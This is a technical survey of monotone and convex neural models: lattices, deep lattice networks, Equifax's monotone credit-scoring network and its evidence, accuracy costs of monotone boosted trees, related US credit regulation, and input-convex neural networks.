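A lattice with D inputs and two grid points per input has 2^D corners. Each input has 2^(D−1) edges, and the entries must be in order along each edge, so making all the inputs monotone takes D·2^(D−1) constraints. Five inputs need 32 corners and 80 constraints, but 20 inputs need 1,048,576 corners and 10,485,760 constraints. Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 inputs.

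Computing a prediction from all those corners is slow as well. Simplex interpolation, an alternative to the formula above, uses only D + 1 of them. With two inputs, it cuts the square into two triangles along a diagonal and interpolates between the three corners of the triangle that contains the input. The same ordering rule guarantees monotonicity, and accuracy is usually similar. For 20 inputs, Gupta and colleagues measured 750 nanoseconds per prediction with simplex interpolation and about 12 milliseconds with the full formula.

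A calibrator is a learned piecewise-linear function that transforms a single input before it reaches the lattice. For example, the tenth review of a restaurant probably matters more than the thousandth, so a calibrator might map 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 reviews to 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The calibrator is monotone if these values never decrease, and a monotone lattice applied to its output is then monotone in the number of reviews. Without calibrators, the lattice needs more grid points to represent such a curve. In a task with five inputs, Gupta and colleagues needed 1,024 parameters without calibrators and 57 with them for about the same accuracy. Calibrators can also assign numbers to categories, such as countries, and to missing values. However, they make training non-convex, whereas fitting a lattice alone is convex for the usual losses.

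Ensembles replace one large lattice with many small ones and take a weighted sum of their outputs. Fifty lattices with five inputs each have 1,600 corners and at most 4,000 constraints. The sum is monotone if every lattice is monotone and has a non-negative weight. But two inputs can only affect each other's slopes if they share a lattice, so the grouping matters. Canini, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, choose the groups with an algorithm called Crystals. It trains a small lattice on every pair of inputs and measures how much the slope in one input depends on the other. In the restaurant example, the slope in the rating is 0.4 with few reviews and 0.7 with many, so the squared difference is 0.09. If the difference were zero, the two inputs could go into separate lattices without loss. Crystals puts pairs with large differences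 in the same lattice. On a task with 12 inputs, Crystals could take a thousandth of the computation needed to search through random groupings.

If the lattices share their calibrators, a program can merge them into a single lattice after training without changing the function. Canini and colleagues trained 300 lattices with nine inputs each on a problem with 14 inputs, then merged them. This cut the number of entries from 153,600 to 16,384 and reduced memory use and prediction time by a factor of ten.

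### Deep lattice networks

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes networks that alternate three kinds of layers. Linear layers mix the inputs so that training can find useful groupings. They use non-negative weights for monotone inputs and a separate matrix of unrestricted weights for the others. Calibration layers map each result into the range a lattice accepts, and lattice layers combine the results in small groups. If a lattice has at least one monotone input, the next layer must be monotone in that lattice's output. Every path from a monotone input to the final output then consists of monotone functions.

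The calibrators and linear layers are necessary for depth to help. "Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" proves that stacking lattices directly, with the usual interpolation and no shared inputs, gives only a function that one larger lattice could represent. The paper also shows that a lattice with simplex interpolation can compute the minimum or maximum of its inputs exactly. A linear layer followed by two such lattice layers can therefore reproduce a min-max network, and so approximate any partially monotone function on a box. The paper's experiments used the usual interpolation, which this argument does not cover.

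### Returning to the constraints during training

A training step can put the entries out of order, so the program projects them to the nearest permitted values. In a calibrator, it replaces out-of-order values with their average, so 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 becomes 0.2, 0.45, 0.45, 0.9. Lattices are harder because each entry has several neighbours, and correcting one pair can put another out of order. "Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" (You et al., 2017) uses an iterative solver for this.

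Gupta and colleagues found exact projection after every step impractical. Instead, their program followed each step until it reached a constraint, then continued along the boundary. This kept the lattice monotone throughout training, though the entries sometimes got stuck until a later step freed them. Even with this method, training was generally at least ten times faster without the constraints.

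TensorFlow Lattice, Google's software library for these models, uses Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles repeatedly through small groups of constraints, projecting onto one group at a time. In *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) ran only ten rounds after each training step and a longer projection at the end, which satisfied the constraints "to within numerical precision". The entries can therefore be slightly out of order during training, and the guarantee depends on the final projection. A program can check the result by comparing each pair of neighbouring entries once.

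### The experiments of 2017

Seungil You and colleagues compared six-layer networks with three older designs on four tasks. One was to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, using the public Adult data set. The other three came from "a large internet services company", which the paper does not name, although all five authors worked at Google. They were to classify what a user wanted, to predict the score that human raters would give a search candidate, and to decide whether a candidate contained useful information. Each design had to be monotone in the same inputs.

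| Task | Inputs (monotone) | Training examples | Deep lattice network | Crystals ensemble | Min-max | Non-negative ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 90 (4) | 26,065 | 86.08% | 85.87% | 84.63% | not tested |
| User intent, accuracy | 49 (19) | 241,325 | 72.48% | 72.01% | 72.02% | not tested |
| Rater score, squared error | 10 (10) | 1,565,468 | 1.2096 | 1.2109 | 1.3447 | 1.3939 |
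| Usefulness, accuracy | 9 (9) | 62,220 | 65.26% | 65.13% | 63.65% | 62.88% |

The deep networks performed best on all four tasks, but their lead over the simpler ensembles was small. On the usefulness task, the lead was about 10 of the 7,919 test cases, too few to distinguish from chance. On the rater scores, the deep network did slightly better than the ensemble but had 81,601 parameters, compared with 1,980. The result for user intent is more convincing because the models were trained only on data from the United States and tested on a large set from 20 other countries.

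Both lattice designs clearly outperformed the min-max networks on three of the tasks. Newer monotone networks have since done better than deep lattice networks on the small benchmarks used by Sartor and colleagues, most clearly on the car data.

### What monotonicity does for ranking

A ranking system has to score every candidate, but its training data come mostly from candidates that an earlier system ranked near the top. An unconstrained model can therefore learn odd rules for lower-ranked candidates without losing accuracy on its test data.

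In their 2015 work on YouTube, Gupta and colleagues used a lattice to choose which videos to suggest after the one a user had just watched. The lattice had 12 inputs, such as how often people watched both videos in the same session, and its score had to rise with each of them. With three grid points per input, it had 531,441 entries. The training set contained 400 million pairs of videos. In half of them, a user had clicked one video and passed over the one listed directly above it.

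On held-out clicks, an unconstrained lattice ordered the pairs about 0.5% more accurately than the monotone one. But in live experiments, where the models had to rank all videos, the monotone models did better on measures of user engagement. Gupta and colleagues attribute this difference to bias in the click data. They don't report the size of the gain, so its practical value is hard to judge.

Monotonicity can also enforce a goal that the data do not reflect. Users may click on familiar videos even if they would prefer fresher ones in the long run. If the score must rise with freshness, an older video can never outrank a fresher one that is otherwise identical. The rules are still simplifications. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a high view count is usually a good sign, but that people eventually tire of very popular videos.

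Another task was to score how well an advertisement matched a search query. The score had to rise with five measures of the match. An earlier model made of many one-step decision trees produced frequent ties, and in live experiments its scores fluctuated with small errors in the inputs. A lattice is continuous, so its score doesn't jump when an input changes slightly.

Monotonicity can also improve accuracy when training data are scarce. Gupta and colleagues trained models on 8,000 examples to recognise whether two listings described the same business. The monotone lattice was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for an unconstrained lattice and 81.2% for a random forest.

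In hotel search, *MERIT* (2025) uses a monotone structure so that hotel owners can understand the ranking rule and see how to improve their position. The paper notes that deep lattice networks can improve precision but make the model more complex.

There is some first-hand evidence that companies use lattices. Narayan and Zhao (2020), in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, plot a lattice model "used within Google" with two inputs, one monotone and one unconstrained, but they do not name the product. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports second-hand that production ranking systems have used lattices.

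### Other shapes

Designers can impose other rules in the same way, as long as each rule is a linear inequality between table entries.

A trust constraint makes one input strengthen the effect of another. For example, a star rating should count for more when it rests on many reviews. The restaurant lattice satisfies this constraint, because raising the rating from lowest to highest adds 0.4 to the score with few reviews and 0.7 with many. However, a later layer can break the constraint, even if that layer is monotone. If the next layer caps the score at 0.4, the rating still adds 0.4 with few reviews, but only 0.1 with many, since the score goes from 0.3 to 0.4.

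A stricter version of the rule still holds after any increasing function is applied to the output. It requires that more reviews raise the score of a top-rated restaurant and lower the score of a badly rated one. The restaurant lattice breaks this rule, because its score at the lowest rating rises from 0 to 0.3 with more reviews. The stricter rule can also reduce accuracy. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* reports that, on a user-intent task, the stricter rule raised the squared error from 0.752 to 0.764, while the simpler rule left it almost unchanged at 0.751.

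Dominance makes one input matter more than another. In a sales forecast, last week's sales should influence the prediction more than sales from two months ago. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues tested this on weekly sales of 811 products. As they added more past weeks, an unconstrained lattice fitted the training data better but predicted new data worse. Requiring the forecast to rise with past sales reduced this overfitting, and dominance reduced it further.

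Under diminishing returns, each further step in an input has a smaller effect than the one before. Narayan and Zhao give the example of distance to a coffee shop, where each extra kilometre should lower the output less than the last. A calibrator with evenly spaced points might have the values 1, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.2, with drops of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extends such rules to lattices with several inputs and combines them with monotonicity.

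These constraints seem to help most when new cases differ from the training data. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues predicted how often people had installed Google Play Store apps. When they trained on family apps and tested on all other categories, monotonicity and dominance together lowered the squared error from 1.279 to 1.250. The constraints made no measurable difference when they split the apps at random.

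### TensorFlow Lattice and recent work

Google presented TensorFlow Lattice in a post in October 2017 (Gupta, Pfeifer and You, *TensorFlow Lattice*). The library is still available, and its TensorFlow documentation covers monotonicity, trust, convex and concave shapes, and functions with a single peak or valley, but development has slowed. According to TensorFlow's *Releases* page, version 2.1.0 kept the library compatible with newer versions of TensorFlow by switching to an older programming interface, and version 2.1.1 only fixed bugs. An October 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates the last change to July 2024. In 2026, Anaconda's *tensorflow-lattice* page still listed 2.1.1 as the latest version.

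Researchers also use lattices to forecast probabilities. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) predicts cumulative distribution functions for several future times. Such a function gives the probability that a quantity, say tomorrow's electricity demand, will be at most a given value. This probability can never fall as the value rises, so monotonicity cannot be a mistaken assumption about the data. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) had already used deep lattice networks to predict quantiles, which have a similar constraint: the 90th percentile, for example, can never be below the median.

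A lattice takes a fixed list of inputs, so it has no built-in way to represent how the effect of an event fades over time. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out this limitation, which also applies to most other monotone networks.

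## What does monotonicity give credit scoring, and what does it cost?

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and lenders know in advance whether many of its inputs should raise or lower it. A delinquency, a payment overdue by a set time such as 30 days, should never improve the score. If it did, a borrower could get a cheaper loan by missing a payment. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a reason such as "too many delinquencies" is misleading if having fewer of them can lower the score.

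### From a score to a list of reasons

Lenders report these reasons as standard phrases called reason codes. A common way to choose them is to calculate how many points the applicant loses on each input compared with its best possible value, and list the largest losses first. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a paper from the credit bureau Equifax, call this method "points below maximum" and describe it as an industry standard.

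Suppose a score starts at 850. It loses 2 points for each percent of the credit-card limit the applicant uses, and 5 points for each year the oldest account is short of ten years. The table gives the points lost for delinquencies in two versions of the model.

| Delinquencies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost, monotone model | 0 | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| Points lost, unconstrained model | 0 | 60 | 90 | 50 |

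An applicant has three delinquencies, uses 40% of their card limit and opened their oldest account six years ago. In the monotone model, these lower the score by 110, 80 and 20 points, to 640, so the delinquencies are the first reason given for the score. If one delinquency drops off the credit file, the score rises to 660.

The unconstrained model could have learned its odd last value from a few people with three delinquencies who happened to repay. It gives the same applicant 700 points and lists delinquencies as the second reason, after card use. But if one delinquency drops off the file, the score falls to 660, so an applicant with two delinquencies could gain 40 points by missing another payment.

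In this example, how much one input lowers the score doesn't depend on the others. In a neural network it can, so the program needs a fixed point of comparison. In *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, an Equifax patent (Turner and McBurnett, 2021), the program sets every input to its best value, replaces one with the applicant's value, and records how far the score drops. It repeats this for each input.

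Monotonicity makes each input's best value easy to find, because it lies at one end of the input's range. In an unconstrained network, the best value can lie in the middle of the range and shift with the other inputs, so the program would have to search for it separately for each applicant. In a second Equifax patent, *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020) consider that search infeasible for millions of consumers at the moment of scoring.

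McBurnett and colleagues also tried Shapley values, which divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. If the reference is the average score, some inputs raise the applicant's score and others lower it, which doesn't directly explain a rejection. If the reference is the score with every input at its best value, an unconstrained model can still give positive contributions, but a monotone model gives only zero or negative ones, which the lender can rank as reasons for the rejection.

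Acting on a reason from a monotone model can't lower the score if the other inputs stay the same, but it may not raise it either. Suppose the score is 600 + 200·min(a, b), where a and b range from 0 to 1, and an applicant has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Starting from the best values, a = b = 1, lowering a alone to 0.5 reduces the score by 100 points and lowering b alone to 0.2 reduces it by 160, so both appear as reasons. But raising a alone doesn't change the applicant's score, because b is still the smaller of the two. McBurnett and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they write that the score of a consumer who acts on the reasons "will always improve".

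### What the rules require

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that lenders must give specific reasons for a rejection even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act.

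Changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes three:

- Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group.
- The ban on discouraging applicants now covers only statements, including images, and no longer covers practices such as the choice of branch locations.
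- For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise not get credit.

None of the three alters the duty to give reasons. At least two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) mentions one in the District of Columbia. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026.

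US bank regulators also issue guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative AI but covers other machine learning, including the scoring models discussed here. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model's design but doesn't mention monotonicity.

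The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Such systems must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight.

None of these rules requires a monotone score. Yew Lee Tan, in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, likewise calls strict monotonicity in every input a commitment the modeller chooses, "not a regulatory mandate". Monotonicity is one way for lenders to give reasons that make sense. They have long had it from logistic regression, which is monotone in each input because it adds up weighted inputs. Constraints let them keep it in a more flexible model.

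### NeuroDecision

Equifax sells a monotone neural network for credit scoring called NeuroDecision. In a press release, Equifax (2018) said that customers had been able to use it since March 2018. The company called it the first machine-learning method for credit scoring "reviewed by regulators and credit scoring experts", which does not necessarily mean that regulators approved it.

The patent by Turner and McBurnett, which goes back to applications from 2015, describes a trial-and-error method. A program checks whether the score moves in the expected direction with each input. If it doesn't, the program drops inputs or changes the number of units or layers until it does.

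The method in the patent by Turner, Jordan and Joshua instead constrains paths through the network. A path leads from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, and the product of its weights may not be negative. Weights of 2, −1 and −3 are allowed, since their product is 6, but 2, −1 and 3 are not, since their product is −6. To get the slope of the output with respect to an input, you multiply each path's product by the slopes of the activation functions along that path, then add the results for all paths from that input. NeuroDecision uses sigmoids or similar functions, whose slopes are always positive, so without negative products the output can never fall when an input rises.

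This rule permits some negative weights, but with sigmoids it allows exactly the same functions as requiring non-negative weights. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a designer can take a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are negative, flip the signs of those weights and the unit's bias, and absorb the leftover constant into the next layer's bias.

Training adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times a smooth measure of the most negative path. After each training run, the program checks the paths. If one is negative, the program raises λ and trains again. If the predictions are too inaccurate, it lowers λ. It accepts a network only when no path is negative and the predictions are accurate enough.

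NeuroDecision is therefore not strictly monotone by construction, because training can produce a network that isn't monotone. But its penalty acts on the weights, unlike the slope penalties that Alif and Afrin tested, so a network without negative paths is monotone for every possible applicant. Checking a network for negative paths takes only multiplication.

Default risk can fall and then rise as an input increases. Equifax's August 2019 talk *Explainable AI in Practice* reports that, in British data, card holders who use about 10% to 20% of their limit default least often. Equifax splits u, the percentage of the limit used, into two inputs, min(u, 10) and max(u, 10). The model's predicted risk may only fall as the first increases and only rise as the second increases. The model is then monotone in both new inputs but not in card use itself, so a good explanation has to refer to the right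 part of the range.

### Equifax's evidence

All the results in this part come from Equifax, which has a commercial interest in them. Its clearest examples concern the reasons. McBurnett and colleagues trained an unconstrained network and a NeuroDecision network on 200,000 consumers to predict serious delinquency on subprime car loans. In the unconstrained network, the score rose with the total amount past due. They attribute this to overlap between the inputs. If several inputs measure nearly the same thing, a network can give one of them the wrong sign and compensate with the others.

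They also report that 99.79% of the reason codes from the unconstrained network differed in content or order from NeuroDecision's. But with 56 inputs, two sensible models could also rank the reasons differently, and a mismatch doesn't show which list is better.

A simpler model cannot replace the network as a source of reasons for its scores. McBurnett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs as another NeuroDecision network and used it to explain the network's scores. The regression's reasons differed from the network's for 95% of consumers. For one consumer, none of the regression's four reasons matched any of the network's four. This mismatch does matter, because the regression did not produce the scores it was supposed to explain.

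The claims about accuracy are weaker. McBurnett and colleagues write that every unconstrained network they compared with NeuroDecision did worse than it within a few months of deployment, but one result in the 2019 talk doesn't fit that claim. The talk reports accuracy as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 for random ranking and 100 for perfect ranking. On later data about prime borrowers, NeuroDecision scored 56.5, ahead of an existing scorecard at 55.8 and an unconstrained network at 55.4. On later data about subprime borrowers, it scored 30.5, behind the scorecard at 32.9 and the unconstrained network at 31.1. Equifax warned that the later subprime results might be unreliable and pointed to held-out subprime data, where NeuroDecision scored 34.2 and the scorecard 31.5.

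### The price of monotonicity in boosted trees

Many lenders use boosted trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups, called leaves, with questions such as "more than one delinquency?" and gives everyone in a leaf the same value. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

To make a tree monotone in delinquencies, the training program rejects any split that would assign a lower risk to the group with more of them. It also has to limit the values that later splits assign. Suppose a split gives the group with few delinquencies a value of 0.02 and the other group 0.06. A later split on income could create a leaf of 0.08 within the first group, which is higher than the value for some applicants with the same income and more delinquencies. XGBoost, a widely used library, prevents this by keeping all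 later values in the first group at or below the midpoint, 0.04, and all those in the second group at or above it. Every tree is then monotone, and so is their sum, so the guarantee is as strong as that of a network that is monotone by construction.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy models lose under monotonicity constraints. The study covers five public data sets and three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). For each of the 15 combinations, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without. Both used the same training and test cases, inputs and range of settings, so the constraints were the only planned difference. Koklev constrained an input only if its effect had a clear direction on economic grounds, and left ambiguous inputs, such as age, unconstrained.

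The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The loss from the constraints is relative, so a fall in AUC from 0.800 to 0.792 is a loss of 1%. Koklev also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). It increases when the probabilities are badly calibrated, for instance when far more than 10% of the loans with a predicted risk of 10% default. The table shows the range across the three libraries. Negative numbers mean that the constraints helped.

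| Data set | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC loss | Brier increase | AUC loss, directions reversed (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% | about 4% |
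| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% | 2.5% |

On the two largest data sets, the constraints hardly reduced predictive performance. The Lending Club result is the most realistic, because Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, as a lender would have to. The German test set has only 300 cases, too few to tell a small loss in performance from a small gain.

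The Polish company bankruptcy data are the exception, and the AUC understates the loss in performance there. Fewer than 5% of the companies went bankrupt, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on finding those few, was 14% to 16% lower for the constrained models. Their predicted probabilities were also clearly worse, which matters to a lender that uses them to set interest rates or reserves.

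Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for so few cases. Another possible cause is that some of the assumed directions didn't suit the financial ratios in the Polish data. The last column of the table shows what happened when Koklev reversed all the directions, so that a higher income, for example, had to raise the risk. On Give Me Some Credit, this made the loss about 100 times as large, which confirms that the original directions were right. On the Polish data, it made the loss only 1.6 times as large.

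The reversal also shows how much wrong directions hurt performance. Averaged over the five data sets, XGBoost lost 0.9% of its AUC with the intended directions and 8.6% with the reversed ones. A lender unsure about an input's direction loses little by leaving that input unconstrained.

Koklev split each data set into training and test cases only once and did not test neural networks. The losses in accuracy may differ for networks, although Alif and Afrin's monotone networks also lost little.

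### Comparing two monotone models

Tan argues that monotone networks should be compared with monotone boosted trees, rather than with unconstrained models as is usual. A lender using those trees already has the monotonicity guarantee, so a monotone network is worth adopting only if it is better than the trees.

The argument concerns histories, such as the share of a credit limit that a customer used each month. Lenders typically summarise a history in a few hand-picked numbers, such as the average of the last six months, the highest value and the number of months above a threshold. None of these can fall when one month's use rises, so if monotone trees take them as inputs, the score is monotone in every month's use. Tan therefore compared such a system with a network that learns its own summaries and is also monotone by construction. The network tracks a running average that gives recent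 months more weight and the highest level so far, and it learns how quickly older months should lose influence.

Tan used only synthetic data because the true link between history and risk, and the best achievable accuracy, are then known. The results show what can happen, but not how often it happens in real portfolios. With plenty of training data, the network and the hand-picked summaries were about equally accurate on the main tasks. A fixed set of summaries lost up to 0.019 of AUC when the influence of old months faded at a rate the set did not cover. But the network's AUC was never more than 0.004 higher than that of the best set of summaries.

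The network could not learn every summary. It reproduced running averages almost perfectly but did worse on the longest run of high months, and much worse on a statistic that depends only on the early part of the history. Adding a suitable monotone summary by hand fixed each failure.

The models differed more clearly on values beyond the training data. A tree has no splits above the highest training value, so its output is flat from there on. If no customer in the training data owed more than $50,000, trees give debts of $60,000 and $600,000 the same risk, which monotonicity allows. Tan's network ends in a strictly increasing function, so it kept ranking such cases. This could matter in a recession, when many customers move outside the range of the training data at once.

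A test on real loans slightly favours the trees. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes a project with the Spanish bank Sabadell, supervised by the Bank of Spain. On later loans, monotone XGBoost improved on logistic regression by 2.6% and NeuroDecision by 2.0%. The improvements without constraints were 3.5% for XGBoost and 1.9% for an ordinary neural network. The test covers only one bank and Equifax gives no margins of error, but the company had no reason to make its own product look worse than a free library. The earlier comparison by McBurnett and colleagues, in which XGBoost produced illogical reasons, used XGBoost without constraints, so it supports monotonicity but not the choice of a network over trees.

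There is little evidence that a monotone network is better than monotone trees for an ordinary table of applicant data. A network is more useful if the lender wants to learn from raw histories, needs sensible rankings outside the training range, or wants a score that changes smoothly instead of in steps.

### What monotonicity leaves open about fairness

Monotonicity guarantees one kind of fairness. If a score is monotone in all its inputs, an applicant who is at least as good as another on every input can't get a lower score. But in most pairs, each applicant is better on some inputs, and monotonicity doesn't determine how the lender should weigh a high income against a short credit history.

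Monotonicity also doesn't settle which inputs are fair to use. The monotone model at the start of this section deducts 45 points from someone whose oldest account is one year old, even if that person has never missed a payment. Many recent immigrants are in this position. Equifax's 2023 talk lists young people, renters, people with low incomes and recent arrivals in the EU among those who find it harder to get credit or pay more for it. A monotone score can preserve all of these gaps. In the Sabadell project, Equifax reports that NeuroDecision cut the share of rejected applicants by 25% within the bank's accepted risk, but an overall figure can hide large differences between groups.

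Monotonicity doesn't determine whether such a gap is lawful. Cooley notes that Regulation B still prohibits intentional discrimination and the deliberate use of a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race or sex. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still prohibit unintended disparate impact. To detect disparate impact, a lender has to compare rejection and repayment rates across groups, because a monotonicity check tests only how the score responds to each input.

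## How is a network made convex in its inputs?

A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex, but it is also monotone in every input, and most convex functions are not. An input-convex neural network (ICNN) avoids this side effect. It restricts only the weights that act on hidden units, and it connects the input directly to every layer. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, define each layer as

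zᵢ₊₁ = g(Wzᵢ + Dx + b),

where x is the input and zᵢ is the output of the previous layer. Each layer has its own W, D and b. The entries of W must be non-negative, and the activation g must be convex and non-decreasing. The direct weights D and the biases b may have any sign. The first layer has no W, because no hidden units come before it, and the last layer usually leaves out g so that the output can be negative.

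ReLU meets the condition on g, and so does softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. The sigmoid doesn't, because it is concave for positive z.

The proof of convexity proceeds layer by layer. Each unit in the first layer applies g to a linear function of x, so it is convex in x. If every unit in layer i is convex, so is each entry of Wzᵢ, because W is non-negative. Adding Dx + b preserves convexity because a linear function has no curvature, and applying g preserves it by the composition rule. Every unit in layer i + 1 is therefore convex, and the argument repeats up to the output.

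An ICNN can represent max(x, y), which ReLU networks with only non-negative weights cannot approximate. The ICNN computes it as x + ReLU(y − x), using a direct connection from x to the output and a hidden unit with weights of −1 on x and 1 on y.

### One hidden unit, four choices of sign

The function max(x, 2x − 1) has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 2 beyond it. It equals x + ReLU(x − 1), so it needs one hidden unit and one direct connection. The table shows what happens when one of the three weights changes sign.

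| Weight changed to −1 | Function | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| None | x + ReLU(x − 1) = max(x, 2x − 1) | Yes |
| Direct connection | −x + ReLU(x − 1) = max(−x, −1) | Yes |
| From the input to the hidden unit | x + ReLU(−x − 1) = max(x, −1) | Yes |
| From the hidden unit to the output | x − ReLU(x − 1) = min(x, 1) | No |

Convexity depends only on the weight on the hidden unit's output. The unit adds an upward bend at the point where it switches on, and a negative weight turns that into a downward bend.

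### What the direct connections add

An ordinary ReLU network can pass its input x unchanged through a layer with two hidden units, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). An ICNN can't do this subtraction because its weights on hidden units must be non-negative. Without direct connections from the input to later layers, the output of a ReLU ICNN with a hidden layer is a non-negative combination of non-negative numbers plus a bias. The output can never fall below that bias, so the network can't represent even f(x) = x on the whole number line.

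On a bounded range, a shift lets a ReLU unit pass its input through unchanged. For example, ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x for every x above −10. Leaving out the direct connections therefore requires extra units but doesn't rule out any convex shape. Amos and colleagues included them to give the network more representational power. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, later trained ICNNs successfully without them by choosing better starting weights.

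### Convexity in only some inputs

Often only some inputs should have a convex effect. Suppose a network predicts a person's discomfort from the room temperature x and the hour of the day c. At any given hour, discomfort might grow with the distance from a preferred temperature t(c):

f(x, c) = m(c) · |x − t(c)|.

This is convex in x as long as m(c), which measures how much the temperature matters at that hour, is not negative. The preferred temperature can follow any curve over the day.

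A partially input-convex network generalises this idea. An ordinary network with no sign constraints processes the free inputs c and produces three sets of numbers, p, q and r, for each layer of the convex part:

zᵢ₊₁ = g(W(zᵢ ∘ p) + D(x ∘ q) + r).

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Here p rescales the hidden units, q rescales the direct inputs, and r replaces the bias. Like m(c), p must not be negative, so the network replaces its negative entries with zero. The entries of q and r may have any sign. Once c is fixed, p, q and r are constants and the formula is an ordinary ICNN layer, so the output is convex in x.

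Amos and colleagues prove that a partially convex network with k layers can represent any fully convex or ordinary feed-forward network with k layers. To represent a feed-forward network, the partially convex network makes its output linear in x, with slopes equal to the feed-forward network's outputs.

### Choosing the starting weights

ICNNs have the same initialization problem as monotone networks with non-negative weights. Positive and negative terms can't cancel, so the average value can grow from layer to layer. The units in a layer also become strongly correlated because they all add up the same positive values.

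Hoedt and Klambauer start the biases below zero to cancel the growing average. They choose the weights' mean and variance so that the size of the values and the correlation between units stay the same from layer to layer. The correlation can't be zero with non-negative weights, and at 1 all units would do the same thing, so they aim for 0.5. For a layer with 100 inputs, their formulas give a mean weight of 0.018, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bias of about −0.74. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, which produces many tiny values and a few large ones.

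They tested this on image classifiers with five hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs, ICNNs with default starting weights could not reduce the training loss as far as an unconstrained network, whether or not the ICNNs had direct connections. With the new starting weights, an ICNN without direct connections learned about as well as the unconstrained network, and almost matched its test accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tox21, a set of twelve tests for toxic effects of molecules, the new starting weights raised the average AUC from 78.3% to 80.6%. The method has not yet worked well for convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use.

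### Keeping the weights non-negative

Amos and colleagues set negative weights to zero after every training step. Engineers still do this, for example in *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026). In *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026), Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira consider the method efficient and reliable but note that it can slow training by undoing part of each step. They suggest taking larger steps by moderately raising the learning rate, although too high a rate makes training unstable.

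Clipping also does not reliably settle which weights should be zero. Training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (Siahkoohi, 2026) points out that this noise keeps pushing weights off zero and back.

Reparameterization keeps weights non-negative without clipping. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), a method for learning material models, computes each such weight as the softplus of a free number v. Softplus flattens as v falls, so less of the gradient reaches v. At v = −2.94, only a twentieth of it does. A weight that gets close to zero can therefore stay there for a very long time. The exponential function has the same problem. Squaring v also keeps the weight non-negative, but the slope of v² is 2v, so the gradient vanishes at v = 0 even if a larger weight would reduce the loss.

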